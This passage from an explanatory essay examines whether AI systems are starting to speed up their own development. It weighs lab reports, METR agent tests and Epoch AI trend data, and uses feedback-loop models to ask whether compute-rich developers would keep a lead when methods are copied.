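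Revenue creates another loop, in which a better model earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within companies. With this loop included, the research loop doesn't need to be as strong, but they have not yet estimated how much weaker it could be. In 2026, Anthropic earned more than OpenAI with fewer chips, so this loop didn't favour the larger fleet.

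### Has it begun?

Anthropic wrote in September that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". Its earlier essay *When AI builds itself* claims that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but says that full self-improvement has not arrived and isn't inevitable. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared choices that its researchers and Claude made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

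*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, argues from Anthropic's own test scores for Mythos Preview that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. A single jump is weak evidence of a faster trend. By June, OpenAI's best public model was level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index.

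Tests of agents working alone are less encouraging. METR used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version to start from and up to $10,000 each to spend, but they made only small contributions. OpenAI's median researcher spends $600 a day on agents, which would pay for four hours of a person's time at the same hourly rate.

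Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit, leaving the apples that are harder to reach. Progress may likewise surge after a laboratory adopts new agents, then fade as the remaining improvements get harder. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly judged in May that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

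Fast progress doesn't prove there is a strong loop, because people and chips can also produce it. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds 9 to 10 points to the index, and efficiency has tripled each year, which adds about 7. Together these slightly exceed the 15 points a year that Epoch AI measured, so ordinary growth can account for the recent pace without a loop.

The case against a coming acceleration isn't strong either. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the economic study, finds no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The economic study leaves open whether the 9% will rise to 15% within a few model generations, and only the laboratories have the data to settle it.

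### Copying the methods

Whether a strong loop would favour the largest fleet depends partly on how more chips affect the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. In its simplest version, more compute speeds up research but doesn't change whether improvements multiply, which depends on how much a better model helps research and how fast the research gets harder. Developers with similar models and similar ways of using them would therefore reach the point where improvements multiply at about the same time, and the largest fleet would gain a head start in the race that followed.

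The development cycle also limits how fast a lead can grow, because an improvement can feed back only after it reaches the next model. Adding chips can't raise that limit. With a feedback strength of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small lead would take at least 1.9 years to double, while with a strength of 2 it could double every six months.

In Burtsev's model, copying can make progress at two laboratories speed up when neither would speed up alone. Suppose each laboratory has a loop with a strength of 0.59, and each improvement at one also produces half as large an improvement at the other. The combined strength is then 0.59 + 0.5, or 1.09. Neither laboratory gains a lasting lead from this, because each benefits from the other's work.

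In practice copying takes time, and the same delay leaves a rival further behind when progress is faster. If efficiency triples every year and a rival copies everything six months late, the leader stays about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival, or 3.6 points ahead. If agents made progress three times as fast, efficiency would rise 27-fold a year, and the same delay would put the leader almost 11 points ahead. The leader would then have regained a substantial lead in models, even though all its methods eventually leaked.

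Copied methods may also be less useful to a rival with fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. After two years at these rates, the same published research would have given a developer training at the largest scale a 6.3-fold gain and a small developer a 2.3-fold gain.

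Automation could slow copying too. Burtsev lists ways laboratories learn from one another, including published science, shared software and a common labour market. Researchers who change jobs take years of experience with them, but an agent that finds a better training method stays with its owner. If agents make more of the discoveries and developers release fewer of their best models, a lead built by a fleet could last longer than the few months that separated the leading developers in 2026.
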